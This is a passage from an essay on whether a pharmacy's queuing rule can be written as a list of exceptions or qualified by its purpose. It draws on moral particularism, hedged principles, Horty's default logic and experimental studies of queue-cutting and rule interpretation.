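Suppose three of the ten features suspend the queue and the other seven make no difference. The rule is then "serve people in order of arrival, unless someone is seriously ill, the fire alarm is ringing or the tills are down". With these three exceptions, the rule settles all 1,024 kinds of case. At least one exception applies in 896 kinds, and none applies in the other 2⁷ = 128. In a real pharmacy, though, nearly every working day would fall into one of those 128 kinds.

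Now suppose that changing any one of the ten features always reverses the verdict, as with ten switches that all control one light. Half of the 1,024 kinds of case then have the verdict "serve the person who arrived first". The pharmacist might try to list them as conjunctions, such as "someone is ill, and the alarm is silent, and the tills are working". But a conjunction that leaves out a feature covers kinds of case that differ only in that feature, and these have opposite verdicts. Each conjunction therefore has to mention all ten features and covers only one kind of case, so she needs 512 conjunctions, with 5,120 conditions in total.

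Yet this strange norm has a very short rule: serve the first person if an even number of the ten features are present. So a list of exceptions can be hopelessly long even when the norm has a simple pattern. A drafter whose list keeps growing may need a different kind of rule instead of more clauses.

Most possible norms have no such shortcut. Each of the 1,024 kinds of case can have either verdict, so there are 2¹⁰²⁴ possible norms. If we write rules as strings of 0s and 1s, fewer than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ of them have under 1,000 digits, so fewer than one norm in 16 million can have a rule that short. The table itself takes only 1,024 digits.

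Nobody could learn a norm from examples if all these arrangements were equally likely. A trainee who had seen the right verdict for 1,000 kinds of case still couldn't predict the verdicts for the other 24, since every combination of them would fit what she had seen. Real trainees learn when to make an exception after seeing far fewer cases. This is good evidence that norms such as queuing have some pattern, as Jackson, Pettit and Smith say, but it isn't evidence that three exceptions are enough to describe that pattern.

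Generalists and particularists disagree partly about which of these norms moral norms resemble. Jackson, Pettit and Smith describe a verdict that changes twice. Breaking a promise seems wrong, then right when we learn that it was necessary to save a life, then wrong again when we learn that it also caused many more deaths. This looks like the switches, but breaking a promise is also wrong if it causes many deaths and saves nobody, whereas with the switches that single change would have made it right. A verdict can keep changing as we learn more facts and still follow a short rule, which in all four cases here is that breaking the promise is wrong unless it prevents more deaths than it causes.

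The calculation also assumes that we know which ten features matter. A particularist who rejects any finite formula must hold either that the features never run out or that some lack simple yes-or-no answers. Perhaps anything could matter in some circumstance, including the colour of a customer's shoelaces. Critics object that this flattens morality by putting shoelaces on a level with promises, a subject Tuck (2025) revisits in *Moral Particularism and the Non-Flatness Requirement*. In response, some philosophers say that promises matter by default and shoelaces only when something special makes them matter, while others add a general hedge to each principle.

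Even a finite table may be impractical, because someone has to decide each verdict. For thirty features, the pharmacist would need 34 years to fill in the table at one verdict a second without stopping.

### Rules for one shop

Particularists are usually concerned with morality as a whole. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism* says that one of their chief motives is that brilliant people have searched for true moral principles throughout the history of philosophy, and none of these principles has won wide agreement. This is some evidence that nobody will codify morality soon. It is much weaker evidence that nobody can codify the norms for queuing in a pharmacy, because people who disagree about whether Kant was right may still agree about who should be served next.

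Holism also leaves room for local rules. It is the view that a feature could count differently in some possible case, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that this allows the feature to count the same way in every actual case. In a small pharmacy, the enablers that make order of arrival a reason to serve someone first are nearly always present. Customers can walk in freely, they know when the shop opens, and nobody has tricked the others into staying away. The rule need not mention these conditions as long as they hold.

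A rule can be useful without explaining why an action is right. The encyclopedia illustrates this with two pieces of stock market advice. "Buy low and sell high" explains what success is but does not tell an investor what to do today. "Have a diversified portfolio" is more helpful, although it explains less. "Serve people in order of arrival" is more like the portfolio advice. Dancy could accept it as a reminder of what usually matters, though he would say that a perfectly sensitive pharmacist would not need it.

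Few shops can count on perfectly sensitive staff. A pharmacist who judges each case separately can always find some difference between her cousin and the other customers, and Dancy admits that this kind of special pleading is a genuine worry. He recommends looking again, as hard as one can, at the reasons in the case. That is good advice for an honest person who has made a mistake, but it offers the other customers little protection against a dishonest one. (Brad Hooker objects that people who reject principles are also hard to predict.)

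Particularism matters more in practice when someone moves a rule to a new setting. Dancy thinks that if a feature mattered in one case, we may conclude that it might matter in another, but not that it must. Suppose the pharmacy's owner sends his rule of serving people in order of arrival to an emergency clinic after a flood. People with cars arrive in the morning, while people whose streets are under water arrive on foot in the afternoon, when the medicine has nearly run out. Order of arrival was a fair way to choose among people who could all get to the pharmacy, but at the clinic it mostly reflects who owned a car. The owner could not have learned this from ten years of satisfied customers at the pharmacy.

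## Can a rule be qualified by its own purpose?

A pharmacist who gives up trying to list every exception can still write a rule, such as "normally, serve people in order of arrival" or "serve people in order of arrival, unless that would defeat the point of queuing". Several philosophers defend hedged principles like these, which allow for exceptions without listing them. But it is hard to explain what the hedge means. If "normally" means only "except when you shouldn't", the rule is never wrong, but it doesn't help anyone who doesn't already know what to do.

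### Making a norm more specific

Henry Richardson's proposal is closest to an ordinary list of conditions. In "Specifying Norms as a Way to Resolve Concrete Ethical Problems" (1990), he suggests that people can often resolve a hard case by making a norm more specific instead of weighing it against other norms. One norm specifies another if it meets four conditions. Both norms must be of the same type, such as two requirements. Every case of acting on the narrower norm must also be a case of acting on the original. The narrower norm must add clauses about such things as who should act, when, where, how or why. The added clauses must be relevant to the original norm.

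"Treat customers fairly by serving those with similar needs in order of arrival" is a specification of "treat customers fairly". Adding "on Tuesdays" would narrow the norm further, but the result would not be a specification because the day of the week has nothing to do with fairness. The norm's purpose therefore limits which conditions a drafter may add. Richardson also wants the new norm to fit well with the other norms people accept on reflection.

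Townsend, Paterson and colleagues (2022), in *From Pluralistic Normative Principles to Autonomous-Agent Rules*, use this method to derive instructions for care robots. They derive several from the principle of dignity, such as addressing a user by her preferred title and leaving doors open so that she can move around. Designers could not deduce the instruction about doors from dignity alone, because they also have to know how the user gets about and that she values doing so without help. Townsend and colleagues accept this, saying that applying a principle is "never mechanical", always involves judgement and may lead people to revise the principle.

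Specification explains how a purpose can guide someone writing a rule. But once the pharmacist has written the narrower rule, her staff have only its words to guide them. When the wording works badly for a particular case, she has to specify the norm again.

### Understanding what promises are for

In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), T. M. Scanlon proposes a principle about promises with several detailed conditions, but he still relies on the understanding of the person who uses it. Roughly, if Ana deliberately leads her neighbour to expect that she will collect his prescription, knowing that he wants to be sure of it, and each understands what the other is doing, then she must collect it unless he releases her. The principle holds only "in the absence of special justification", and Scanlon doesn't list the special justifications.

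He thinks people don't need one. Anyone who understands what promises are for can see that accepting some excuses would make promising pointless, while refusing others would make promises too burdensome to give. If Ana could stay at home because there was something good on television, her promise would give the neighbour no assurance. If she had to go even though her son had just broken his arm, she would be foolish ever to promise anybody an errand.

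This suggests a similar test for queues. A queue still works if everyone who collapses goes first, but not if everyone with a bus to catch does. A pharmacist who had never considered either case could work this out.

The test is harder to use when the excuse is only fairly good. Suppose Ana has forgotten that her son is in a school play at half past five. Accepting this excuse would make promises a little less reliable, and refusing it would make them a little more burdensome. Someone who understands promises knows that both effects matter, but she still has to judge which matters more.

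### Principles with an "unless" clause

Other philosophers try to put the exceptions into the principle without listing them. In "Principles and Particularisms" (2002), Richard Holton does this by adding "that's it". A simple version is "if an act is a killing, and that's it, then it is wrong". "That's it" means that no further fact about the case, together with some other true principle, would overturn the verdict.

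If the killer was defending herself, "that's it" is false, so the principle remains true but does not apply. A longer principle might be that killing in self-defence is permissible, and that's it. This too could fail to apply, for example if the attacker was a small child she could have picked up instead. Holton can therefore hold that there is a principle behind every correct verdict, even if the list of principles never ends. But to use one of them, the pharmacist needs to know that nothing else in her shop matters, which is what she had hoped to learn from the rule.

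Ridge and McKeever offer what they call default principles. One for promises would be:

*If an act would keep a promise, and no other feature of the situation explains why this is not a reason to do it, then it is a reason to do it.*

The word "explains" makes this more than a truism. It implies that when a promise doesn't matter, something else, such as a threat to poison the promisor's dog, must account for that. A particularist who thought that promises sometimes don't matter, with no further explanation, would have to reject the principle.

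Default principles differ from "default reasons," which some particularists use to try to explain why promises matter more regularly than shoelaces. In *Turning on Default Reasons*, Ridge and McKeever argue that nearly every way of distinguishing default from non-default reasons is either implausible or too weak to help the particularist.

Väyrynen, in *A Theory of Hedged Moral Principles* (2009), criticises a similar but weaker formula, that lying is always a reason against an act "unless something occurs to prevent" it from being one. Everyone already knew this, and it doesn't help anyone recognise or explain an exception. A default principle is slightly better because it at least implies that exceptions have explanations. But if a trainee pharmacist learned that arriving first matters unless something explains why it doesn't, they still wouldn't know what to look for.

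Mark Lance and Margaret Little try to describe the conditions in which a feature has its usual significance. Väyrynen gives their formula as:

P(∀x)(Gx □→ Mx)

Under privileged conditions, any act with feature G would have moral property M. For example, under these conditions, the fact that a statement is a lie always counts against making it. Lying to the other players in Diplomacy, a board game that depends on deceit, is not wrong at all, because the players agreed to it beforehand, in circumstances where the usual objection to lying still applied. A person who understands lying can see how the game departs from those circumstances and what difference this makes.

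A pharmacy where anyone can walk in presumably has privileged conditions for serving people in order of arrival, and the clinic in the flooded town does not. This seems right, but it doesn't explain why free access makes conditions privileged. Lance and Little treat the connection between a thing and its privileged conditions as part of what it is to be a lie or a pain, and they explain it no further. Väyrynen doubts this because he thinks a person can fully understand what pain is without knowing under which conditions it is bad.

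### Hedging a principle by its basis

Väyrynen instead asks why a fact counts as a reason in the first place. He calls the answer its normative basis, meaning the property that makes the fact a reason and explains why it is one. The general form of his hedged principles is:

*Any x that is G is M, provided that x instantiates the designated normative basis of G's contribution to M.*

For lying, this means that an act's being a lie is always a reason against it if the act has whatever property makes lying objectionable. The principle doesn't name that property, so people with different moral theories can accept it. Väyrynen compares a simple theory that lying is objectionable because it undermines the useful practice of trusting what people tell us with another that says it is because we owe the listener the truth.

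Both theories can allow lying in Diplomacy, but for different reasons. The theory about trust allows it if players believe each other just as easily after the game, while the theory about owing the truth allows it if they agreed to play a game of deceit. If players had agreed to the game but stopped trusting each other at work because of it, only the second theory would allow the lies.

On Väyrynen's account, an exception is legitimate when, and because, the basis is missing. The same property explains both why the rule applies in ordinary cases and why it doesn't apply in exceptional ones. Suppose order of arrival matters because it gives people with similar claims a roughly equal chance of being served early. This explains why it matters on an ordinary morning at the pharmacy, and why it doesn't matter at the flooded clinic or when a man gets to the front by telling everyone else that the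 pharmacy is closed. Even a complete list of exceptions would not show what the flood and the lie have in common.

The account also handles exceptions to exceptions. A promise made under threat is normally not binding, but Väyrynen describes an aggressor who is threatened into promising not to invade another country and may still have to keep that promise. A drafter who lists exceptions would have to add a clause about just threats, whereas Väyrynen needs only to ask whether the promise still has whatever makes promises binding.

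The frequency of exceptions doesn't matter either. Väyrynen imagines a violent world, like that of the *Mad Max* films, where most killings are in self-defence. A hedged principle against killing would still explain why the other killings were wrong. Similarly, the rule about order of arrival might fail for every patient at the clinic and still explain why customers at the pharmacy should wait their turn.

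Queues raise a difficulty for this account, because the formula refers to *the* basis, and order of arrival seems to have several. Väyrynen considers a similar objection that some promises may bind us because it would be irrational to abandon our own commitments, and others because the other person has a right to what we promised. He replies that "promises ought to be kept" would then express two principles, each with its own basis.

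If so, "serve people in order of arrival" may also express several principles. When a shopper with two items stands behind someone with a full cart, the principle based on fairness gives the cashier a reason to serve the person with the full cart first, but the one based on efficiency does not. The formula correctly separates these considerations, but the cashier must choose between them.

Väyrynen also allows that the basis itself may have exceptions. Suppose lying is objectionable because it undermines the listener's autonomy, but someone has behaved so badly that he deserves to be deceived. Lying to him would still undermine his autonomy, yet the fact that a statement would be a lie may be no reason against making it. Väyrynen suggests that in many such cases we might conclude that we had misidentified the basis, or that a deeper one explains the exception. This is reasonable, but it means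 that a pharmacist who has found a plausible basis for her rule cannot be sure that the rule needs no further conditions.

### The pharmacy queue in default logic

These principles mostly concern whether a fact is a reason at all, but a pharmacist also needs to get from reasons to a decision. When a customer collapses, the woman at the front of the queue still has a claim, though the sick customer's is stronger. Väyrynen's formula can describe either a reason or an overall verdict, but it doesn't show how to get from reasons to a verdict.

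The philosopher John Horty has worked out a way to qualify a rule by its own purpose, based on a logic that the computer scientist Raymond Reiter introduced in 1980. In ordinary logic, adding a premise never removes a conclusion. If all birds fly and Tweety is a bird, then Tweety flies, whatever else we learn about him. But if we know only that birds normally fly, we should stop concluding that Tweety flies when we learn that he is a penguin.

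Horty, in *Developing Default Logic as a Theory of Reasons*, starts with a set of facts, a set of default rules and an ordering that shows which defaults are stronger. A default has the form X → Y, which means that X normally supports Y. Before reaching a conclusion, a reasoner has to choose which defaults to accept. Four definitions limit her choice:

- A default is *triggered* if its "if" part follows from the facts together with the conclusions of the defaults she has accepted.
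- It is *conflicted* if those facts and conclusions already imply the opposite of its own conclusion.
- It is *defeated* if a stronger triggered default supports the opposite conclusion.
- It is *excluded* if those facts and conclusions imply that she should set it aside, in which case it cannot be triggered.

The reasons in a case are the "if" parts of the triggered defaults. A default is binding if it is triggered but neither conflicted nor defeated. The reasoner should accept all the binding defaults and no others. Horty adds a condition to stop a default such as "if A, then A" from supporting itself.

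Suppose Ruth and Omar are the only customers in the pharmacy, so that not serving Ruth next means serving Omar. The pharmacist has three defaults:

- ORDER: Ruth arrived first → serve Ruth next.
- EMERGENCY: Omar appears to be seriously ill → do not serve Ruth next.
- PRETENCE: Omar is only pretending to be ill → set EMERGENCY aside.

EMERGENCY is stronger than ORDER. At first the pharmacist knows only that Ruth arrived before Omar. This triggers only ORDER, so she should serve Ruth.

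Then Omar clutches his chest and gasps for breath. This triggers EMERGENCY, while ORDER remains triggered because Ruth arrived first. The two defaults support opposite conclusions, and EMERGENCY is stronger, so it defeats ORDER and the pharmacist should see to Omar.

As she comes round the counter, she notices that a friend of his is filming, and that Omar is grinning at the camera. This triggers PRETENCE, which excludes EMERGENCY. Nothing now defeats ORDER, so she should serve Ruth after all. (EMERGENCY has to refer to how Omar appears. If it required him to be really ill, the discovery that he was pretending would contradict the pharmacist's information instead of adding to it.)

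In Horty's logic, a default that excludes another can also be excluded itself. Suppose the health authority is running a drill in which pharmacists must treat actors exactly like real patients. A further default, DRILL, excludes PRETENCE during a drill. EMERGENCY then applies again, and the pharmacist should see to Omar.

| What the pharmacist learns | Binding defaults | Who goes next |
|---|---|---|
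| Ruth arrived first | ORDER | Ruth |
| Omar appears to be seriously ill | EMERGENCY | Omar |
| Omar is pretending | ORDER, PRETENCE | Ruth |
| There is a drill | EMERGENCY, DRILL | Omar |

Each new fact reverses the conclusion, although every earlier fact remains true and the pharmacist never changes a rule.

Omar's acting does not outweigh his apparent illness. In *The Logic of Reasons*, Nair and Horty (2014) use a similar example to argue that weighing alone can't explain how reasons interact. Eric says that Tweety is a bird, and Rachael says that Eric can't tell birds from other things. Rachael removes the reason to believe that Tweety is a bird, but she gives no reason to think that Tweety isn't one, since she may have no idea what Tweety is.

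Some philosophers treat exclusion as an extreme case of weakening, in which a reason's weight drops to nothing. Horty once developed a theory on which a default is excluded when its priority falls below a threshold. But any weaker default would then be excluded too. When the pharmacist sees Omar grinning, she should set EMERGENCY aside but keep ORDER, even though ORDER is weaker. Horty makes the same point with an example in which a captain gives a soldier an order, a major forbids it and a colonel says to ignore the major. The soldier should obey the captain.

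The logic does not always give a single answer. Suppose Omar and another customer, Lena, both collapse, and the pharmacist has no default that ranks one emergency above the other. She could consistently accept the default for helping Omar or the one for helping Lena, but not both. Horty thinks it can be sensible to pick either one. She could also accept only the conclusions that both choices support. She would then know that Ruth must wait, but not whom to help first.

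In *Reasons as Defaults*, Horty applies his account to particularism by examining Dancy's argument from holism. Omar's gasping is a reason to help him until the pharmacist sees the camera, and then it is no longer a reason. Holism describes this kind of variation, but a few general defaults produce it. Thomason (2012), reviewing Horty's later book, also titled *Reasons as Defaults*, writes that Horty argues for a more moderate view than Dancy's.

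### The qualification problem

The pharmacist could have put everything into one rule, such as "if Ruth arrived first, and either Omar does not appear ill, or he is pretending and there is no drill, serve Ruth next". This rule gives the same verdicts as the four defaults for these facts. But she would have to rewrite it whenever she thought of another exception, and Horty doubts that anyone has ever formulated a fully qualified rule.

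The computer scientist John McCarthy met the same difficulty in the 1970s while trying to represent common sense for computers. A person can cross a river in a rowing boat, provided that the boat has oars, the oars are not broken, they fit the rowlocks, the boat does not leak, and so on. McCarthy called this the qualification problem. No one could list everything that might prevent even a simple action from working, but people cross rivers without such a list.

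McCarthy's remedy was to write "people can cross a river in a boat, unless something is abnormal", and to have the computer assume that as few things are abnormal as its information allows. It would then treat a boat as usable until it learned of a leak. Similarly, the pharmacist can rely on EMERGENCY until something triggers PRETENCE, so she does not have to prove that Omar isn't acting before she runs to help him.

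But someone still has to write the exceptions, even if the reasoner doesn't have to check for them. If nobody has included PRETENCE, the pharmacist's rules require her to serve Omar first, however widely he grins. A computer that has no information connecting leaks with sinking may accept that a boat has a hole in it and still conclude that it can cross the river. Horty and McCarthy show how to reason with an incomplete set of exceptions, which is what people do most of the time, but they don't show how to complete it.

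Someone also has to decide which defaults are stronger. Horty mentions several grounds, including how specific a default is, how reliable its source is and who has authority. He also lets defaults rank other defaults, so that a reasoner can work out some priorities. But she needs something to start from, and the logic does not imply that illness matters more than order of arrival. Nair and Horty don't expect it to, and they compare it to ordinary logic, which can show that a conclusion follows from premises without showing that the premises are true.

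### Who does the work?

Adding "unless this defeats the purpose of queuing" makes a rule accurate only because the people who apply it must judge what the purpose requires. Staff can't use the clause unless they already understand queues, in which case they don't seem to need it. Two pharmacists could accept the rule and still disagree about every difficult customer.

Väyrynen concedes part of this. He says a hedged principle alone omits "a whole lot of information" about what makes particular acts right or wrong, and that people can derive verdicts from it only by adding a view about its basis. But he thinks a person can use a principle without fully understanding its basis. Someone may believe freedom of expression is important without knowing whether this is because it keeps governments honest or because it lets people think for themselves. She can still be confident that a government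 should not ban protests at its officials' speeches, since either explanation supports that verdict.

This is his best reply, and it works well in the pharmacy case. A trainee who is unsure whether queues exist to serve equality or efficiency can still see that neither is a reason to leave a man on the floor. But Väyrynen claims only that an incomplete grasp can make people's judgements reliable "within a certain range". Outside that range, as with the shopper who has two items, the trainee needs to know which explanation is correct.

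Väyrynen also argues that a useful rule can contain moral terms. "No vehicles in the park" contains none, and lawyers have argued about it for decades, whereas hardly anyone disputes that it is wrong to torture innocent people for no gain. So a clause that refers to fairness is not necessarily harder to apply than one that refers to vehicles. This is true where people agree about what is fair, but a fairness clause would not stop a dishonest pharmacist from deciding that fairness required her to serve her cousin.

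Another objection is that the basis makes the original rule unnecessary. If lying is wrong only because it betrays trust, the real wrong seems to be the betrayal rather than the lie. Väyrynen accepts that some hedged principles are false for this reason. But he points out that a fact can be a reason because of its connection with something more basic. Wasting another year in a dull town is a reason not to go back there, because it is a way of making one's life worse. Similarly, the fact that Ruth arrived first can be a reason to serve her, because doing so is a way of treating the customers fairly. It is also much easier to see who arrived first than to see what is fair.

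Horty can answer the objection about judgement differently, because his defaults need not mention a purpose. A trainee can apply PRETENCE by looking at Omar, without any opinion about what queues are for. Her rules are usable even though they are incomplete, and when the owner discovers another kind of exception, he can add a default without changing the old ones.

The drawback is that the rules will give wrong answers in cases nobody has thought of. Arnold and Scheutz needed the premise that any finite set of riders people can apply without consulting a norm's purpose will sometimes conflict with that purpose. Horty's defaults are a finite set of riders in a more convenient form, so the premise, if true, applies to them too. The premise doesn't cover Väyrynen's clause, because people can't apply that clause without consulting the purpose. Neither account shows that the premise is false.

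### Telling an exception from a mistake

Väyrynen's clause may be more useful to someone learning a norm than to someone who already knows it. Thomason raises a problem about how people learn defaults. We have good theories of how people learn probabilities, but a default is not a probability, even a very high one. A person who believes that birds normally fly and then sees a penguin has to decide whether the penguin is an exception or evidence that she was wrong. Thomason is not sure that anyone has even the beginnings of a good theory of how to decide this.

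Suppose a trainee on her first morning in a pharmacy sees twelve people served in order of arrival, except for one man who was struggling to breathe and went first. He may have been an exception to that order, or the rule may be to serve regular customers first and he was the only regular.

Väyrynen's account suggests a way to decide, although he does not present it as an answer to Thomason. If the trainee knows that order of arrival is meant to choose fairly among people with similar claims, she can treat the man as an exception, because his claim was much stronger than anyone else's. She can also predict that the pharmacist would do the same for a woman having an allergic reaction. If the pharmacist served her own cousin first, the trainee could conclude that the pharmacist had made a mistake, or that the shop did not really follow the norm.

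This works only if the trainee doesn't revise her view of the purpose whenever a case doesn't fit it. If she sees the cousin go first and decides that the queue must also exist to strengthen family ties, no case could show her that she has misunderstood the queue's purpose.

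## What do people do when a rule and its purpose conflict?

People who work out a norm's limits from its purpose should be able to judge exceptions they have never met before, while people who remember a list of exceptions should do well on familiar cases but have little basis for judging new ones. Psychologists have looked for this difference mainly in judgments about queues, while experimental philosophers of law have studied how people apply written rules, such as a ban on vehicles in a park.

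### Twenty-five reasons to cut in line

Awad, Levine and colleagues (2022), in *When Is It Acceptable to Break the Rules?*, recruited 407 people online and analyzed answers from the 301 who passed an attention check. Each participant read about a line at a deli, a bathroom or an airport security check, and said whether it was acceptable for someone to cut in line for various reasons (25 in all). Participants also judged how much better or worse off the cutter and the people in line would be, and what would happen if everyone in that situation cut in line.

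Almost nine in ten people would let a diabetic customer who urgently needed sugar go ahead of others, and about 85% would let a man go ahead to replace a dropped soup spoon. Only about a fifth would let someone go ahead to get a sandwich. People split nearly evenly over a refill of tap water, but fewer than a third would let a customer go ahead to buy a soda, although serving a soda might take no longer than refilling water.

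Awad and colleagues considered two simple rules that might explain these answers. "No cutting" fails because people accepted cutting in many of the cases. "No cutting unless you want something other than the main service" explains the answers about the spoon but not those about the diabetic, who wants to buy food like everyone else. They also argue that a simple rule would produce all-or-nothing results, whereas acceptance varied by degrees across the cases.

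This last argument is weak. Participants could answer only yes or no, so the percentages show how many people accepted a case, not how acceptable any one person found it. The percentages would look much the same if each participant had followed a rigid list of exceptions but their lists differed. The study also didn't test a longer list, such as "unless you are ill, are repairing something or need to put right an order you have already waited for".

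By a rough calculation, a list that gave the majority's verdict for each of the 25 cases could match about 72% of individual answers. The published averages used for this estimate seem to include some people whom the main analysis left out. When the researchers later built a model that also used each person's ratings of the consequences, it predicted about 79% of answers.

People who disagreed about a case often disagreed about its consequences too, and a single list for everyone can't represent that disagreement. But the ratings may not have caused the verdicts. Someone who had already decided that the man could have his spoon might have rated the harm to others as small to be consistent.

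Participants' ratings of the cost to others affected their verdicts, but their ratings of the benefit to the cutter had no clear effect. The researchers infer that people were generally thinking only about the cost to others. That seems at odds with the diabetic case, since participants accepted her more readily than the man who wanted a sandwich. However, the test compared people who were judging the same case. Nearly everyone may have agreed that the diabetic had a great deal at stake, which would explain why they accepted her more readily even if small differences in their ratings didn't affect their verdicts.

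### What if everyone did it?

Of all the ratings, those for "what if everyone in this situation cut in?" were the most closely related to people's verdicts. Psychologists call this way of thinking universalisation. Levine, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues had already studied it in *The logic of universalization guides moral judgment* (2020), using a scenario about a fishing village where a new hook would let people catch more fish. They told participants exactly what would happen if various numbers of villagers used the hook. For example, the fish population would collapse once seven villagers used it.

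People in a real queue have to work out such things for themselves, so in *When it is not out of line to get out of line*, Kwon, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2023) made 39 videos of a game in which eight characters line up to collect water. In each video, one character leaves the line and heads straight for the water. The maps differ in the number of water sources and the width of the paths to them, so leaving the line sometimes inconveniences nobody and sometimes causes a jam. Forty-nine people rated how morally acceptable the character's action was, from −50 to 50, without being prompted to imagine everyone doing it.

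The researchers calculated what would happen if everyone did. Their program sent each character along the shortest path to the water, treating the others as obstacles. They then measured how much time this saved or wasted:

*Change in welfare = (total time if everyone queues − total time otherwise) ÷ time the last character takes if everyone queues*

Suppose the eight characters need 400 steps in total if they all queue, and the last one needs 80. If one character leaves the line and the total falls to 380, the change in welfare is 20 ÷ 80 = 0.25, a small improvement. If they all leave the line, collide and need 500 steps, the change is −1.25. The first figure measures the outcome of what the character actually did, and the second measures how well the action would work if everyone did it.

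In one video with this pattern, two characters at a time could use a narrow path to a well, and a third left the line and slipped in after them. This reduced the total time, but participants still judged it wrong.

The model that best predicted the average judgments combined universalisation with outcomes, including overall welfare, the number of places other characters lost, their total delay and the change in inequality. Its predictions correlated with the judgments at 0.89, where 1 is a perfect match. The correlation fell to 0.84 without universalisation and to 0.83 without lost places. Overall welfare alone reached 0.73 and universalisation alone 0.65. People therefore seem to care about both how a cutter affects the others and what would happen if everyone did the same.

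The model is less informative about how much each factor matters. It fits five factors to only 39 average judgments, and several of the factors measure similar things. Total delay counts against cutting in a version of the model that leaves out overall welfare, but in favour of cutting in the full version. Probably no one approves of delaying people, so the full model may predict well without describing how anyone thinks.

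Kwon and colleagues found that no participant condemned every character who left the line, so none of them was applying the rule "never cut." But the study did not test rules with listed exceptions. One such rule, "stay in line unless you can reach the water without making anyone wait longer," might have matched many of the judgments. A participant could apply it without imagining what would happen if everybody left the line, but because the maps were new to her, she would still have to look at each one and predict who would be delayed.

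Predicting what eight people would do if they all abandoned a queue is hard because each would be trying to predict the others. *How do People Universalize?* compares people's judgments with simulations in which the characters plan with varying degrees of care, to find out what shortcuts people might use.

### What would everyone agree to?

A person in a queue can also ask whether the others would agree to let someone through. White, Bhui and colleagues (2024), in *Moral flexibility in applying queuing norms can be explained by contractualist principles*, tested whether agreement and the purpose of a queue together explain people's judgments. They told American adults about children lining up for a snack at school and asked whether one child could go to the front. In one case, a girl who already had her snack wanted a napkin.

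To estimate when people would agree, they used a formula from Allon and Hanany's *Cutting in Line*. Suppose everyone who queues is sometimes in a hurry and sometimes not. Letting someone through costs a little today, but others may return the favour later. Self-interested people can sustain this arrangement if:

δ/(1 − δ) ≥ [c_L/(c_H − c_L)] × 1/[α(1 − α)]

Here c_H is how much waiting burdens someone in a hurry, c_L is how much it burdens everyone else, and α is the proportion of people in a hurry. The number δ, between 0 and 1, is how much people care about future queues compared with this one.

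If half the people are in a hurry and waiting is three times as bad for them as for the others, the right-hand side is ½ × 4 = 2, so δ must be at least ⅔. If only one person in twenty is in a hurry, δ must be at least 0.91, because people who give way will rarely need the favour themselves. Medical emergencies are much rarer, but if one customer in a thousand has one and waiting is a thousand times as bad for her, a δ of about ½ is enough. Under the formula, the pharmacy's customers can therefore let a collapsed man go first even if none of them expects to collapse.

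White and colleagues represented the queue's purpose with the principle that whoever waits should get the reward. In their first study, with 48 participants, they reduced this principle to whether the child would get a snack by going to the front. They compared the models using a score that rewards accuracy and penalises complexity, where lower is better. The agreement formula alone scored 0.9, the snack rule alone −12.5 and the two together −21.2.

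The snack rule is close to a rule with one listed exception, "wait your turn, unless you aren't here for a snack". It did much better than the formula alone but worse than the combination. This is the closest any of the queue studies comes to a direct comparison with an explicit rule, though the rule had only one exception.

A second study, with 200 participants, varied how long the child had already waited and what the child had received. In one case, a boy had waited his full turn and been given a bag of cookies, half of them crushed. Participants were more willing to let a child go ahead to get something the child had already waited for, and a model that included this factor scored −16.0, compared with −1.4 for the earlier model. *When to Make Exceptions* (2022) describes a related study with 403 participants that included someone who had queued for an apple and found it rotten.

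A list of exceptions to a queueing rule could include "unless your cookies are crushed" and "unless your apple is rotten". But people who understand why someone waits in a queue don't need both entries, and could probably guess what to do about a carton of sour milk.

Queues are familiar, so participants might still have been recalling similar situations. *When rules are over-ruled* (Levine, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2024) used stranger cases. A mysterious man offers Hank a large sum, such as a million dollars, to alter his neighbour's property, for example by painting the house blue. The rule against interfering with other people's property forbids this. Levine and colleagues propose that people decide whether Hank may break the rule by imagining what he and his neighbour would agree to if they could discuss it, a process they call virtual bargaining. They conclude that neither rules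 nor outcomes alone can explain participants' judgments.

Participants are unlikely to have learned an exception for such an odd offer, so the experiment is better evidence against the idea that people rely on a memorised list of exceptions than the case of the man with the spoon. It is weaker evidence about everyday norms, because people may think harder about an absurd offer than about a lunchtime queue.

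People also differ in how they judge these cases. In *Resource-Rational Virtual Bargaining for Moral Judgment*, Trujillo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found that about a third of their participants kept strictly to the rule, while another third used virtual bargaining. In the water game, universalisation helped to predict the judgments of 64% of participants, and lost places helped to predict those of 59%. An average across participants can therefore suggest that everyone weighs several considerations when some people use only one.

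The same person may also reason differently on different occasions. *Resource-rational moral judgment* reports evidence that people follow general rules when little is at stake but reason with more effort when the stakes are high. In one of its dilemmas, a doctor must choose between the first patient in line and a sicker one further back.

### Breaking a rule without doing wrong

Participants in all these experiments judge whether an act is acceptable. A person might think it acceptable for a paramedic to walk past a queue and still say that he broke the rule.

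In *An Experimental Guide to Vehicles in the Park* (2020), Struchiner, Hannikainen and Almeida turned Hart and Fuller's dispute into a set of experiments on rule-breaking. They varied separately whether an act broke a rule's letter and whether it defeated the rule's purpose. If a park banned vehicles to keep the place quiet, for example, a silent memorial truck would break only the letter of the rule, while a man with a loud radio would defeat only its purpose.

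Both a rule's wording and its purpose affected whether people said someone had broken it, but the wording had more influence. People relied more on purpose when they answered spontaneously and more on wording when conditions encouraged analysis. This seems to conflict with the idea that people follow rules quickly and automatically and consider purposes only when they stop to think. But thinking carefully about whether someone broke a rule may draw attention to its wording, whereas thinking carefully about whether he did wrong draws attention to everything else.

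Hannikainen and colleagues extended this work to 15 countries in *Coordination and Expertise Foster Legal Textualism* (2022), with 5,794 participants across all their studies. People generally relied more on a rule's letter than on its spirit, but the size of this difference varied markedly between countries because moral judgments of the act affected people's answers more in some countries than in others. Legal experts were more inclined than other people to set their moral views aside and follow the text.

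The team also had participants play a game in which they had an incentive to give the same answer as a partner they couldn't communicate with. This need to coordinate made them rely more on the rule's literal meaning. A player may not know what her partner thinks a park is for, but both can see that a truck is a vehicle. Two assistants who work different shifts at the pharmacy and want to treat customers alike might also read a rule more literally for this reason.

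The players had a reason to give the answer they expected someone else to give, so they may still have understood the rule's purpose and thought it important. The result suggests that how people apply a rule depends on what they need the answer for, as well as on what they know about the rule.

Turri and Blouw (2015) found that when someone breaks a rule blamelessly, many people say that he didn't break it. Some participants who say that a rule wasn't broken, and so seem to be interpreting it by its purpose, may therefore just be reluctant to accuse anyone.

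### Children and loopholes

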